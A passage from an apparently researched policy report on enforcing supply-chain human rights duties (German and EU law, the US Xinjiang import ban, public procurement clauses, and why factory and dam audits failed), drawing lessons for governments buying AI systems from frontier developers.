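Published accounts disagree on whether BAFA has ever fined a company, and the official figures neither confirm a fine nor rule one out. In 2024 BAFA opened 18 fine proceedings and issued nine warnings but imposed no fines, according to ADVANT Beiten's *Update of German Act on Corporate Due Diligence Obligations in Supply Chains* (2025), a law firm's summary of BAFA's annual accounts. The October 2025 answer reports no fines in the complaint cases that BAFA took up. Between January 2025 and the end of May 2026, BAFA closed 14 fine proceedings, three of them after it had announced that it would drop proceedings for offences that the amendment would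 abolish. The Bundesregierung did not say how the 14 proceedings ended, so one or more could have led to a fine.

BAFA has used its power to order changes at least once. In 2025 it issued an order to a transport and logistics company after checking the company's complaints procedure and who was responsible for managing risks, and the company complied.

Parliament gave the amendment its first reading in January 2026 but had not voted on it by August. The amendment would abolish the duty to report, retroactively to 2023, but keep the due diligence duties. It would also reduce the kinds of breach that can lead to a fine from 13 to four, according to BNW (2025), an association of companies that favour sustainable business. The remaining four concern prevention, remedy and complaints procedures.

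### The United States: a ban at the border

The Uyghur Forced Labor Prevention Act, which took full effect in June 2022, relies on an older ban on importing goods made with forced labour. Normally the authorities need some evidence against particular goods before they can stop them. The act instead creates a rebuttable presumption, so customs officers must assume forced labour unless the importer proves otherwise. The presumption applies to anything made wholly or partly in Xinjiang, or by a company on an official list. It would cover a shirt sewn in Vietnam from Xinjiang cotton, even if the factory treated its own workers well.

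The importer can respond in two ways. It can argue that the act does not apply, by tracing the goods through each stage of production and showing that no part came from Xinjiang or a listed company. For the shirt, this would mean providing purchase and production records from the cotton farm, gin, spinning mill, weaver and sewing factory. Or it can ask for an exception. It must then show by clear and convincing evidence, a demanding standard in American law, that nobody used forced labour to make the goods. It must also have followed the official due diligence guidance and fully answered the authorities' questions. Customs must report every exception to Congress, so officials have to defend each one in public.

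The burden of proof determines who loses when the facts cannot be established. A French claimant who cannot find out what the parent company knew will probably lose. In the United States, an importer cannot bring in shirts if it is unable to find out where the cotton came from. The importer therefore has a reason to collect records before it orders goods, and to drop suppliers that will not provide them.

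US Customs and Border Protection publishes figures for shipments it has detained, released and denied entry. It changed its counting method in January 2026, so earlier and later totals are not comparable. This is one reason published totals differ. The figures are a poor measure of forced labour. Customs may refuse a shipment because the importer's records are incomplete, and the owner may then sell the goods in a country that does not ban imports made with forced labour. Detentions could fall because importers have stopped buying from Xinjiang, because they have become better at hiding the origin of their goods, or because officers are stopping fewer shipments.

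A government buying AI could adopt the same rule without passing a law, by treating a safety claim as false unless the vendor can document it. The integrator would then have to show that the assistant applies the earnings rules correctly, and the benefits agency would no longer have to prove that it misreads them. But the rule works only if honest vendors can obtain the evidence. An integrator that cannot get test records from the developer would fail the requirement even if the model were sound, just as a careful importer may lose a shipment because a spinning mill keeps poor records.

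### How the EU narrowed its directive

In its original form, the EU's Corporate Sustainability Due Diligence Directive of 2024 would have been enforced through both regulators and claims in court. It applied to EU companies with more than 1,000 employees and worldwide turnover above €450 million. Member states had to appoint authorities that could impose fines, and to let victims claim damages under a common European rule on civil liability.

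Directive (EU) 2026/470 cut back the EU's Corporate Sustainability Due Diligence Directive before any company had to comply. It raised the thresholds to more than 5,000 employees and €1.5 billion in turnover. It also removed the common rule on civil liability, so whether victims can sue now depends on each country's law. Companies no longer have to map their supply chains comprehensively, but must search more generally for areas where harm is likely, and large companies face limits on the information they may demand from smaller business partners. Member states have until July 2028 to write the rules into national law, and companies have to follow them from 2029.

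Germany's statistical office estimated that the original directive would cover about 800 companies based in Germany, and about 150 with the higher thresholds that member states had proposed in June 2025. The current German law covers some 5,200, and the government plans to replace it with one that implements the directive. If the new law kept to the directive's thresholds, most of the companies now covered would no longer have a due diligence duty. The directive includes a clause that it is not a reason to lower existing protection. Members of parliament from the Left party asked how the government would respect that clause, and the government answered only that negotiations were continuing.

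Even so, the directive has already influenced one case. Yves Rocher told the Paris court that the directive was irrelevant, partly because the EU was about to weaken it. The court used it anyway, as evidence of a European consensus that due diligence should be mandatory, and used its annex to decide which rights a vigilance plan must protect. Bright and colleagues conclude that companies should not expect the weaker European liability rules to reduce their exposure under French law.

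### Effects and costs

The evidence that these laws have helped workers is thin. In July 2025 the German government told parliament that studies, media reports and feedback from companies and affected people already showed positive effects of the German law (Bundesregierung 2025). But it had no systematic data and said it would collect them in a later evaluation. The official explanation of the law set a June 2026 deadline for that evaluation. In October 2025 the ministries were still discussing it and wanted to coordinate it with the review of the European directive.

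*Wie wirkt das Lieferkettengesetz* (2026), a report by the German non-governmental organisations Germanwatch and Misereor, draws on 21 interviews from the second half of 2025. It finds that many companies are systematically examining the effects of their business on human rights for the first time. The interviews are useful evidence of how the law can work inside a company, but they cannot show how often that happens, and they include no comparison with similar companies that the law does not cover. Both organisations urge caution about the law's effects because structural change takes time.

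Brot für die Welt, a German Protestant aid agency, is more critical in its review of the first two years of complaints. It found mixed results and says the views of affected people carried too little weight. The agency wants BAFA to check whether companies' complaints channels work, as well as whether they exist, and to demand improvements or impose sanctions when they don't work. If BAFA checked only that a channel existed, a factory could pass by posting a telephone number on a noticeboard, even if no worker dared to call it.

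A better study is possible in principle because the German law applied to companies with at least 3,000 employees from 2023 and to those with at least 1,000 from 2024. Researchers could compare wages, injuries or union membership at the larger companies' suppliers and the smaller companies' suppliers, before and after each date. But many factories supply both groups, so improvements made for one customer would also benefit workers filling the other's orders. Researchers would also need to know who supplies whom, which companies do not have to reveal. The same method could show whether companies respond to the law by buying less from poorer countries. A buyer that leaves a risky country reduces its legal exposure, but workers there may lose their jobs.

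Companies object mainly to paperwork and unequal competition. VCI, the German chemical industry's association, welcomes the end of the reporting duty and wants Germany to wait for the final European rules so that its companies do not compete on worse terms. The amendment, as published by the Bundestag, is also meant to limit administrative burdens during the transition. ADVANT Beiten attributes high administrative costs partly to the law's many uncertainties. Smaller companies bear some of these costs too, because customers covered by the law pass questions on to them.

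Other companies fear losing out if the law is weakened. BNW argue that ending the reporting duty penalises companies that already act responsibly, since less careful competitors no longer have to account for their conduct. Those companies have paid for audits, training and better suppliers, and a rival that hasn't can undercut them if nobody enforces the law.

The cost argument is strongest against the reports. Companies prepared 1,437 of them and BAFA examined none, so the reports did not help it find any breaches. The argument is weaker as a reason to restrict fines, because companies that meet their duties do not pay them. Similarly, each document a public buyer requests from AI vendors takes every bidder time to prepare, and if no official has the time or skill to read it, a careful vendor gains no advantage over a careless one.

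## What happened when governments put human rights conditions in their own contracts?

A government can also impose due diligence duties as a customer, through its contracts. It can demand documents, stop ordering or end the contract without waiting for a regulator or a claimant, and a supplier that wants the business has a reason to cooperate. But the buyer's own staff have to do the checking, and many buyers have done little after adding the clause.

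### The US clause against human trafficking

Since 2007, every US federal contract has had to include a clause against human trafficking (Federal Acquisition Regulation 52.222-50). The clause prohibits forced labour and practices that lead to it, such as charging workers recruitment fees or taking their passports. Contractors must report credible allegations to the official in charge of the contract and to the agency's inspector general, its internal watchdog. They must also put the substance of the clause in every subcontract, which makes it a flow-down clause. If a contractor or subcontractor engages in trafficking, the government may end the contract without penalty.

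Since 2015, larger contracts with work or supplies from abroad have carried further duties. The contractor must have a compliance plan that covers recruitment, wages and any housing the contractor provides. The plan must also inform employees of the rules, let them report abuse without retaliation, and explain how the contractor will monitor its subcontractors and drop those involved in trafficking. Before the award and every year afterwards, the contractor must certify that it has put the plan into practice. The Federal Acquisition Regulation's *Certification Regarding Trafficking in Persons Compliance Plan* (2025) sets the threshold for these duties at $700,000, up from $550,000, and exempts goods sold off the shelf.

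In *Human Trafficking* (2024), the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, checked 12 contracts that required an anti-trafficking plan. All 12 contained the anti-trafficking clause, but officials had failed to obtain at least one certification on time for eight of them. They had asked for the plan itself in only one case. When GAO requested the plans, officials produced six, four of which lacked required content. One contractor had submitted its certificate of compliance instead of the plan.

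Twelve contracts are too few to represent all federal purchasing, but inspectors general had found similar gaps elsewhere. At the State Department, none of 13 plans met all the criteria. At the US Agency for International Development, none of 17 plans for work in Asia was complete, and another 10 awards had no plan.

Officials told GAO that the risk on their contracts was low, in some cases because the work took place on a secure military base. Yet military investigators had confirmed that a food contractor on bases in Kuwait withheld wages and passports between 2015 and 2017. Officials on six contracts also worried that asking for plans before the award would deter bidders or slow the process. GAO had found in 2021 that 12 of 14 Army and Navy contracting staff did not know about their oversight duties.

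Penalties were rare too. In the 2022 and 2023 fiscal years, inspectors general at the four agencies GAO examined sent no confirmed trafficking cases to the offices that can bar companies from federal contracts. By August 2026, the agencies had completed one of GAO's nine recommendations, according to GAO. The Department of Homeland Security had introduced a checklist to flag high-risk contracts for further review, but its officials said no contracts had been high-risk.

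A government could adapt this clause for AI by replacing the trafficking plan with a safety plan. It should not copy the exemption for off-the-shelf goods, because developers sell the same general models to most of their customers. It would also need someone to read the plans before it awards the contract, while bidders still have a reason to correct them.

### Gloves for Britain's National Health Service

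British health authorities changed how they bought medical gloves only after a campaign group sued them. The case concerned Supermax, a Malaysian company and one of the world's largest glove makers, which supplied the National Health Service (NHS) through a British subsidiary. Workers at its factories described debt bondage and physical abuse. In October 2021 the United States banned the company's gloves after investigators identified 10 of the International Labour Organization's 11 indicators of forced labour. The Star's *Malaysia workers seek judicial review of Supermax deal* (2022) reports that Canada put its own contract with Supermax on hold.

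In November the British government said it would investigate, according to the Business and Human Rights Resource Centre's *UK government faces legal action over decision to continue sourcing PPE*. On 9 December, NHS Supply Chain still included Supermax's subsidiary among 58 potential suppliers on framework agreements worth £6 billion in total. A framework agreement sets the terms for any later orders.

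The campaign group The Citizens went to court in January 2022, arguing that the authorities had failed to verify what Supermax told them about forced labour, despite growing evidence against the company. The authorities said there were "no substantiated allegations" against their suppliers. In May the High Court found the claim arguable and let it proceed, but the parties settled before the court could decide whether the award was unlawful.

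Wilson Solicitors, the claimants' lawyers, set out the terms in *Ground breaking legal challenge leads to government improving due diligence* (2022). The authorities promised to hold a new competition and not to order gloves from Supermax under the disputed agreement. Bidders would have to provide a recent audit of their entire supply chain covering all 11 indicators, and only those with a low risk on every indicator could join the new framework unconditionally. The terms described do not include compensation for the workers.

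The new rule puts the burden of proof on the bidder, much as US customs law does for goods from Xinjiang. It also makes the decision depend on the quality of the audit.

A benefits agency that set a similar rule for AI would have fewer suppliers to choose from. The NHS had 57 other potential suppliers on the framework, whereas only a handful of companies develop frontier models. Even for gloves, the buyer's bargaining power depended on the market. *Forced Labour in the Malaysian Medical Gloves*, an academic report on supplies to the NHS, describes how power shifted to the manufacturers during the pandemic.

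### Pooled monitoring of electronics factories

A single city or university buys too few computers to influence a factory in Malaysia, and it can hardly afford to investigate one. Electronics Watch, a non-profit organisation founded in 2015, pools the money and influence of many public buyers. It had more than 1,500 affiliates in 14 countries by June 2026, according to its *Our 2025 Annual Report* (2026), and worked with local organisations in 14 producing countries.

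Affiliates of Electronics Watch can put its standard conditions in their contracts and ask suppliers where their products are made. Local groups that workers trust then interview them and collect documents such as payslips and loan records. Electronics Watch takes the findings to the affiliates and to the brands that buy from the factory, often through the Responsible Business Alliance, an industry association. In 2024 its partners monitored 36 factories and eight mines. Electronics Watch (2025) reported that resellers provided 62% of the factory data that affiliates received that year, which eased concerns that only brands could obtain it. An integrator might similarly be able to get more information from an AI developer than the developer's standard contract suggests.

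The largest documented result was at Cal-Comp, which makes printers and external hard drives in Thailand. Workers from Myanmar had paid recruitment fees equal to 30 to 90 days' wages, often with borrowed money. Electronics Watch and a migrant workers' group interviewed more than 60 workers and traced the fees to kickbacks that Thai agencies charged recruiters in Myanmar. In November 2019, three years after the first report to buyers, Cal-Comp agreed to repay the workers. Electronics Watch's *Cal-Comp* (2020) puts the number compensated at 10,570, but more than 1,000 others in a legally separate division had received nothing by early 2020.

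Two Malaysian cases were similar. At Allied Precision Technologies, company representatives abducted and deported a worker who had complained about recruitment abuses. After almost two years of pressure, 203 workers got their fees back, and the case led to repayments for another 178 at a second factory, according to Electronics Watch's *Debt bondage remedied through joint action*. At Elna PCB, a circuit board maker, 250 workers received nearly $1 million. Two brands pressed for changes there while still deciding whether to become customers, according to Electronics Watch's *Stakeholder engagement improves conditions for migrant workers*.

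Electronics Watch chose and wrote up these cases, so they are good evidence that pooled monitoring can obtain remedy, but not of how often it does. The public buyers' influence also cannot be separated from that of the brands. HP had found recruitment fees at Cal-Comp in 2015, before Electronics Watch became involved, and Electronics Watch says the brands' collective pressure was indispensable. Some problems persist even after a factory cooperates. According to Electronics Watch's *Publications*, managers at the Tripod factory in Wuxi, China, accepted the monitors' findings but had not dealt with excessive working hours.

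Sweden's 21 regions, which run the country's public healthcare, use a similar approach. They have all worked together since 2010, according to an article their national coordinator wrote for the OSCE, an intergovernmental security organisation. They share a code of conduct and a contract clause, which appears in full in the WorldCC Foundation's *Due diligence for sustainable supply chains*.

The clause requires suppliers to carry out due diligence, report forced labour and other severe breaches within about two weeks, and name the factories they use when asked. It lets a region audit the supplier and its subcontractors, and share the results with other regions that have equivalent contracts with it. A supplier that does not cooperate or correct a breach may face weekly damages, suspended orders or the end of the contract. The regions also check some suppliers each year. They planned 33 audits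 one autumn, after 26 the year before, according to Upphandling24's *Fler vårdleverantörer granskas*.

An early audit by Region Jönköping found that a glove factory in Malaysia had taken workers' identity documents and made them pay for their own recruitment. Stockholm County Council's *Gloves and computers that hold for review* (2016), the buyers' own account, reports that Ansell, the factory's owner, agreed to pay all future recruitment costs after the region pressed its supplier. *Agents for change* (2018), a report by the Swedish non-governmental organisation Swedwatch, also found that strict conditions can improve workplaces if buyers analyse the risks of each product and monitor continuously.

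Abuse persists in supply chains the regions do not monitor closely enough. In 2025 Swedwatch interviewed 89 workers from nine Pakistani factories that indirectly supplied goods to the EU's public sector, including textiles for Swedish healthcare. Swedwatch found pay below the minimum wage, excessive hours and unsafe workplaces, according to a summary by the Business and Human Rights Resource Centre.

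Swedish central government agencies do less than the regions. In *Government agencies rarely demand decent working conditions among suppliers* (2025), the Swedish National Audit Office found that only one in three of the purchases it examined included labour law conditions, even though they were in high-risk industries. Of the agencies audited, only the transport administration regularly monitored such conditions in detail. The auditors blame legislation that is hard to apply and a lack of support for agencies. The regions get some support of this kind from their shared secretariat, and benefits agencies that use the same few frontier models could set up something similar.

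### Exclusion from German public contracts

Germany can bar a company from public contracts for breaking its supply chain law, even if the breach had nothing to do with a public purchase. Under section 22 of the Supply Chain Due Diligence Act, authorities should exclude a company that has received a final fine of at least €175,000. For some breaches the threshold is €1.5 million or €2 million, and for fines based on turnover it is 0.35% of the company's average annual turnover. Exclusion can last up to three years but ends earlier if the company shows it has reformed. Authorities must hear the company before they decide.

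There is no confirmed exclusion under section 22 and no confirmed fine. The pending amendment would make exclusion even less likely. The act also would not cover a frontier developer with a small office in Munich, because of its employee threshold.

Still, the design saves procurement officials from having to investigate the company themselves, because a regulator has already established the breach. A comparable rule for AI would need a regulator that examines developers and actually imposes penalties.

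### The legal limits on contract conditions

EU procurement law lets buyers set social conditions only if the conditions are linked to the subject matter of the contract. Under the 2014 procurement directive, a condition is linked if it concerns the goods or services at any stage of their life, including production, even when it doesn't affect the finished product. The directive's preamble rules out conditions on general corporate policy, so buyers should not require bidders to have a particular policy on social or environmental responsibility.

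Two judgments of the EU's Court of Justice show how EU law limits the conditions a public buyer can set. In a 2012 case about coffee machines for a Dutch province, the court accepted that a buyer could favour fair trade coffee, but it rejected the way the province had used specific labels and its requirement that bidders meet general standards of socially responsible business. In the *EVN* case of 2003, an Austrian buyer had given points for the amount of renewable electricity a bidder could supply beyond what the buyer would use. The court found that this criterion had no link with the contract, because the extra electricity was for other customers.

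Article 31 of the EU's due diligence directive lets public buyers treat compliance with due diligence duties, including voluntary compliance, as a social or environmental factor when they compare bids or set contract terms. Buyers still have to follow the procurement directives, so that factor must be linked to what they are buying. The EU is also revising its procurement law, and Swedwatch's *Focus area* calls for the new version to make human rights due diligence a minimum standard.

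Outside the EU, many purchases fall under the World Trade Organization (WTO) Agreement on Government Procurement, which applies above certain values to the agencies and services each member has listed. Members may set only conditions for bidding that are essential to ensure a supplier can carry out the contract. In the 1990s, the European Community and Japan used the agreement to challenge a Massachusetts law that penalised bidders for doing business in Burma. The US Supreme Court struck down the law in 2000 because it conflicted with federal sanctions, and the WTO panel never ruled.

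The agreement has two relevant exceptions. One allows measures necessary to protect public safety or human life, as long as they do not discriminate unfairly or serve as disguised protectionism. The other lets a government take action it considers necessary for its essential security interests when it buys arms or makes purchases indispensable for national security or defence. A defence ministry could invoke the security exception for a model that analyses intelligence, but a benefits agency would struggle to invoke it for one that summarises case files.

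### Would a condition on a developer's safety practices survive?

Suppose the benefits agency is in the EU and wants its integrator to use only models from careful developers. Whether its conditions are lawful would depend largely on how closely they relate to the model it is buying.

| Condition on the developer | Link with the assistant | Likely result under EU law |
|---|---|---|
| Test the supplied model, and any replacement, for specified dangers | Part of how the developer makes the model | Lawful if proportionate |
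| Protect the supplied model's weights from theft | Part of how the developer provides the service | Probably lawful if proportionate |
| Apply a safety framework to the release of the supplied model | Part of the decision to offer this model | Arguable |
| Publish a safety framework for every model it develops | Mostly general company policy | Probably unlawful |
| Restrict work on models it has not released | Usually none | Probably unlawful |

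A losing bidder might object that testing whether a model helps with biological weapons has nothing to do with benefit payments. The agency could cite the coffee case, in which the court accepted that the conditions of production could matter even though fair trade coffee need not taste any different. The agency would still have to show that its demands were proportionate, which is harder for a small assistant than for a system used across government.

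The safety framework is the most difficult case. A bidder could call it a corporate policy of the kind the preamble rules out. The agency could reply that the framework determined which tests the model had to pass before release, and so was part of how the developer produced it. That argument works for the model in the contract but not for models the developer uses only internally, which resemble the extra electricity in *EVN*. Since some of the worst risks may come from unreleased models, procurement conditions in the EU would leave a serious gap.

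Careful drafting could narrow the gap. A developer may use the same security team, training methods and incident procedures for many models, so a condition on one model could improve the others. The Swedish regions already limit their code of conduct to operations connected with what they buy. American law goes further on severe forms of trafficking, which it bans in a contractor's conduct generally, while its ban on forced labour applies to work on the contract. Congress could likewise apply AI safety conditions to a developer's conduct generally, although it would still have to respect the trade agreement.

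In *EVN*, the court also held that EU law bars a buyer from awarding points for a claim whose accuracy it cannot effectively check, because doing so would treat bidders unequally. If the agency gave points for capability tests but could not verify the results, a developer that exaggerated could beat one that reported honestly, and the losing bidder could challenge the award.

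## Why do supplier audits miss abuses, and which designs do better?

Public buyers usually rely on an auditor's report to check a supplier's claims, as the NHS authorities agreed to do after the Supermax case, so their decisions can be no better than the auditor's inspection. In the clothing industry, auditors have approved factories shortly before hundreds of people died in them.

### What inspectors checked before three disasters

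On 20 August 2012 the Italian certification company RINA certified the Ali Enterprises garment factory in Karachi under SA8000, a private standard for working conditions. Three weeks later, a fire there killed more than 250 workers, trapped by barred windows and blocked exits, according to the Clean Clothes Campaign, an international network of unions and labour rights groups. A RINA subcontractor had carried out the audit. *Inspectors certified factory as safe before disaster*, in Pakistan Today, reports that its two inspectors assessed the factory in nine areas, including health and safety, child labour and minimum wages. *Italy-based firm under fire for Karachi factory disaster* (Zaheer, 2012) describes SA8000 certification as the result of an audit of a company's policies, procedures and documents. These could all be in order at a factory that locks its doors during a shift.

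RINA says that the factory met the standard at the time of the audit, about two months before the fire, and that conditions then changed. That is possible, but a former worker told the Clean Clothes Campaign that the factory installed fire extinguishers only on days when auditors visited. Even if RINA is right, the certificate was a poor guide to safety, because buyers were still relying on it after the factory had become dangerous.

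The audit at Rana Plaza, an eight-storey building in Bangladesh, did not cover building safety. TÜV Rheinland's Indian subsidiary audited Phantom Apparel, one of the building's five garment factories, in June 2012. The building collapsed in April 2013, killing more than 1,130 people. TÜV said afterwards that it had used the audit tools of a business association and that its system did not cover fire and building safety, according to Human Rights Watch (2018). Yet survivors and campaign groups allege that the audit report described the quality of the construction as good, according to OECD Watch's summary of their complaint. A brand that read this would have had no reason to send an engineer. The complainants also say the auditors missed child labour and violations of freedom of association, so the narrow scope explains only part of the failure.

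The Brumadinho dam in Brazil, which held toxic waste from a mine owned by Vale, collapsed on 25 January 2019 and killed 270 people. Four months earlier, a Brazilian subsidiary of TÜV SÜD, a German certifier separate from TÜV Rheinland, had certified the dam as stable. According to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, TÜV SÜD's employees noticed that the dam did not reach the required stability factor, which compares its strength with the forces acting on it. They then allegedly used a new and faulty calculation to declare it safe. If the allegation is true, a broader inspection or better-qualified engineers would not have prevented the false certificate, because the inspectors already knew about the problem.

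### Why audits miss abuses

An auditor often depends on the company it inspects. The European Center for Constitutional and Human Rights, a legal organisation in Berlin, explains in *More for show than safety* that TÜV Rheinland and similar firms are hired either by that company or by one of its customers. A strict auditor may lose the next commission to a lenient one. A smaller conflict remains when the customer pays, since a brand that needs 50,000 shirts by spring may not want bad news either. The organisation behind a standard can also depend on corporate money. Social Accountability International, the non-profit responsible for the SA8000 labour standard, got much of its funding from corporations, according to Pakistan Today.

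Audits are also short, and the factory usually knows the date. In the audits that *Monitoring Global Supply Chains* (Short, Toffel and Hugill, 2016) examined, suppliers had several weeks' notice of announced visits. That is enough time to clear a blocked exit, send underage workers home or prepare false wage records that show legal hours and full pay. The audit firm in the study trained its staff to detect manipulated payrolls, but an auditor with a day or two on site can compare only a small sample of records with what workers say.

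Workers' answers may be unreliable too. Managers can coach them before the visit, and a machinist who describes unpaid overtime in an interview at the factory may lose her job after the auditor leaves. Auditors told Short and colleagues that factory workers, who are mostly women, speak more openly to female auditors. Interviews held away from the factory by people the workers already trust should help more, and Electronics Watch's partners interview workers this way.

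In Xinjiang, this problem made audits practically worthless. In 2020 several large audit firms, including RINA, TÜV SÜD and Bureau Veritas, stopped labour audits there. The US government had warned that the authorities reportedly detained or threatened auditors and could make them use official interpreters. Under heavy surveillance, a Uyghur worker could not safely tell an auditor that she had been forced to take her job. Auditors could still have checked fire safety, but they could not have ruled out forced labour, which buyers most needed to know about. Because the firms had stopped these audits, importers lacked the usual evidence when the US import ban took effect in 2022.

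Even an honest audit covers only the subjects in its instructions. In *Standards, Audits, Zertifizierungen*, a set of slides on German audit guidance, the lawyers Rothermel, Rünz and Warnking (2025) advise companies to compare each certificate with the risks that the supply chain law covers. They mention gaps in ISO 14001, a standard for environmental management, and ISO 45001, a standard for health and safety. Similarly, an integrator's security certificate would not show a benefits agency that the assistant applied the earnings rules correctly.

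Audit reports usually stay with the companies that commissioned them, so workers at the factory cannot correct a false statement about their wages, and another buyer may not learn that the factory failed an inspection last year. Secrecy also protects auditors, because outsiders cannot compare audit firms' reports with later accidents to see which firms miss the most. The firm that gave Short and colleagues their data did so only on condition of anonymity.

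Finally, auditors seldom face consequences for their mistakes. In 2018, survivors of the Ali Enterprises fire and labour rights groups filed a complaint against RINA with Italy's OECD National Contact Point, whose complaints procedure could not force RINA to sign an agreement. After months of mediation, RINA refused to sign one that would have led to payments to the families and required it to improve its audits, according to Clean Clothes Campaign's *Faulty Pakistan factory audit*.

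The Brumadinho cases may end differently, but they have been slow. A civil claim against TÜV SÜD has been before a Munich court since 2019. After three days of hearings in May 2026, the court still planned to hear technical experts and witnesses, according to the claimants' lawyers (Pogust Goodhead, *Brumadinho dam collapse claim progresses following three days hearing in Munich*, 2026). In Brazil, criminal proceedings against employees of Vale and TÜV SÜD began in February 2026 (ECCHR, *Criminal trial opens in Brazil against Vale and TÜV Süd employees*, 2026). Prosecutors in Munich expect to finish their investigation in late 2026 or early 2027.

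TÜV SÜD denies liability. Its lawyer argued that the operator is responsible for a dam's stability, according to Engineering News' *Germany's TÜV Süd 'shirking responsibility' over 2019 Brazil dam burst, court hears*, and the company pointed out that Vale had agreed to pay €6 billion in damages. The operator does have the main responsibility, since it can reinforce the dam or move people out of the way. But a certificate is useful only if others can rely on it, and an auditor that isn't liable for a false one has little reason to offend a client. However, an auditor facing unlimited liability for a two-day visit might charge far more or refuse to inspect the most dangerous sites.

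### Who pays, and who inspects

Short and colleagues measured how some of these conditions affect the number of violations that auditors report. They analysed 16,795 audits of 5,819 factories in 66 countries, all conducted by one large audit firm between 2004 and 2009. Auditors reported an average of 6.5 violations per audit. The firm had audited each factory at least twice, so they could compare audits of the same factory under different conditions, and a factory's size or location could not explain the differences.

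Auditors reported 8% fewer violations when the supplier or its agent paid for the audit than when the buyer did. They reported 4% fewer when at least one member of the audit team had audited the factory before. The researchers suggest that returning auditors may become friendly with managers or look mainly at the problems they found last time.

The number of reported violations also depended on the inspectors. Teams of men and women reported 7% more violations than all-male teams. More training helped, although a team needed about seven extra courses to report one more violation. More experienced auditors reported more violations, but each additional year of experience added less.

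Unannounced visits found only 0.2 more violations on average, a difference that could be due to chance. This doesn't rule out a benefit from surprise, but many violations, such as a missing emergency exit, are hard to fix in a few weeks even with notice, and a supervisor may still hide the real payroll while an unannounced auditor waits at the gate. A buyer should not expect surprise visits alone to solve the problem.

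The study's main weakness is that the researchers knew how many violations auditors reported, but not how many existed. If an untrained team found six violations and a trained team later found eight, the factory might have got worse between the visits. The researchers controlled for several other explanations, and the audit firm said it chose teams mainly by language and availability, but it did not assign them at random. The study also excluded violations of the rights to organise and bargain collectively because auditors interpreted them differently from country to country. It therefore cannot show whether better teams find the kind of abuse that the Phantom Apparel auditors allegedly missed.

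### The Gujarat experiment

An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat avoided the first of these problems by measuring actual pollution levels separately. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes the experiment, which was run with the state's pollution regulator. Industrial plants with high pollution potential had to hire a private auditor, who visited three times a year, measured air and water pollution and sent the regulator a report.

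Under the system's existing safeguards, auditors had to be recertified every two years, could not audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and could lose their licence for a false report. Yet plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees (some $480) for an audit, while proper measurements at a typical textile plant cost around 40,000, so some auditors were evidently not taking all the measurements they reported.

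The researchers randomly assigned about half of 473 plants to a new system for two years and left the rest under the old one. The new system had four parts:

- The researchers chose each plant's auditor at random.
- A central fund paid the auditor a fixed fee of 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and a modest profit.
- Engineers from independent colleges repeated a random 20% of the auditors' measurements, usually within a couple of weeks. Auditors knew about these back-checks but not when or where they would happen.
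- In the second year, auditors' pay depended on how closely their readings matched the back-checks. The most accurate half received 52,500 rupees per audit, and the least accurate quarter received 35,000.

Towards the end of the experiment, the engineers also checked plants under the old system. Auditors at these plants had reported 7% of readings for particulate air pollution as above the legal limit, but the engineers found 59%. Nearly three-quarters of the auditors' readings were just below the limit, where a false figure would attract little attention. Across all pollutants, auditors had falsely reported about 29% of readings as legal.

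The new system reduced false reports of this kind by about 80%, to roughly 5% of readings. Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time and reported more violations at the plants under the new one, so the improvement did not come only from replacing dishonest firms with honest ones.

Plants under the new system also began to pollute less. Six months after the last audits, their average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower than that of the other plants, a modest difference relative to the usual variation between readings. The reduction was mainly in water pollution and at the dirtiest plants. A few extremely dirty plants under the old system account for part of the difference. When the researchers limit the influence of the most extreme readings, the difference shrinks to a little over half its size. The share of readings within the legal limit barely changed.

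The dirtiest plants had good reason to respond, because the regulator reserved its harshest penalties for them. In the year before the experiment, it cut off water or electricity to about a tenth of the plants. Accurate reports would probably have had less effect if nobody had acted on them.

Duflo and colleagues tested the four parts as a package, so they cannot say how much each contributed. Reported pollution levels rose sharply when accuracy began to affect auditors' pay, which suggests that the bonus helped. Duflo and colleagues also argue that the parts depend on one another. A plant that can choose its auditor will look for a lenient one even if a central fund pays. Random assignment would not help much if the fee were too low to cover laboratory tests.

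This may explain why the effect was much larger than the 8% that Short and colleagues found. They compared audits that differed in who paid, whereas the Gujarat experiment changed who chose the auditor, how much the auditor earned and whether anyone checked the work. The studies also measured different outcomes, so the two figures are not directly comparable. Still, a buyer that only takes over paying the auditor should probably expect a small improvement.

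The method works best for what a second team can measure again. An engineer can take another water sample ten days later, but cannot repeat a worker's conversation with a threatening supervisor. A second tester could also retest the benefits assistant by giving it the same sample of claimants' files and comparing the results, as long as the model had not changed in between. It would be much harder to recheck whether the developer's managers had ignored a warning from their own staff.

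### The Bangladesh Accord

After Rana Plaza, clothing brands and trade unions signed the Accord on Fire and Building Safety in Bangladesh, which eventually covered more than 200 brands and about 1,600 factories. The German human rights network Forum Menschenrechte and its partner organisations (2024) present the Accord as a positive example in a paper that is mostly about the defects of standards and certificates.

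The Accord employed its own engineers to inspect buildings for structural, fire and electrical dangers. It published the findings, repair plan and repair progress for each factory. Workers could bring safety complaints to the Accord and had the right to refuse unsafe work.

The most important difference from an ordinary audit was that the agreement bound the buyers. Brands had to make sure their suppliers could afford the repairs, and had to stop buying from a factory that refused to make them. Short and colleagues report that the brands agreed to spend hundreds of millions of dollars on safety improvements. If a brand broke its commitments, the unions could take it to binding arbitration. They brought two cases, and both were settled, one for $2.3 million.

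By 2019, factories had repaired about nine in ten of the dangers found in the first inspections, by the Accord's own count. These repairs are better evidence than a certificate because engineers returned to check them. But factories were not randomly assigned to the Accord, and the government and a separate group of mainly North American brands were also inspecting factories at the time, so the Accord cannot be credited with every improvement in Bangladeshi factory safety. The effect of publishing the findings also cannot be separated from the effect of the binding duties, because both applied to the same factories.

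The Accord covered safety but not wages or working hours, and its inspections did not originally include boilers. After a boiler exploded at the Multifabs factory, the Accord began a boiler safety pilot because neither national inspectors nor social audit firms covered the danger well enough, according to Clean Clothes Campaign's *Failing workers by design*. Even good inspectors need a way to add risks that their original list left out.

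In Gujarat, a regulator could punish a plant after a bad report. Brands in Bangladesh had no such power over a factory, but they could help pay for a fire door or take their orders elsewhere, and the Accord required them to do so. A government buyer is in a similar position to those brands. If the benefits agency commissioned an excellent assessment of its assistant but could renew the contract whatever the result, the integrator would have little reason to fix the problems the assessor found.

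### Audits as one source of evidence

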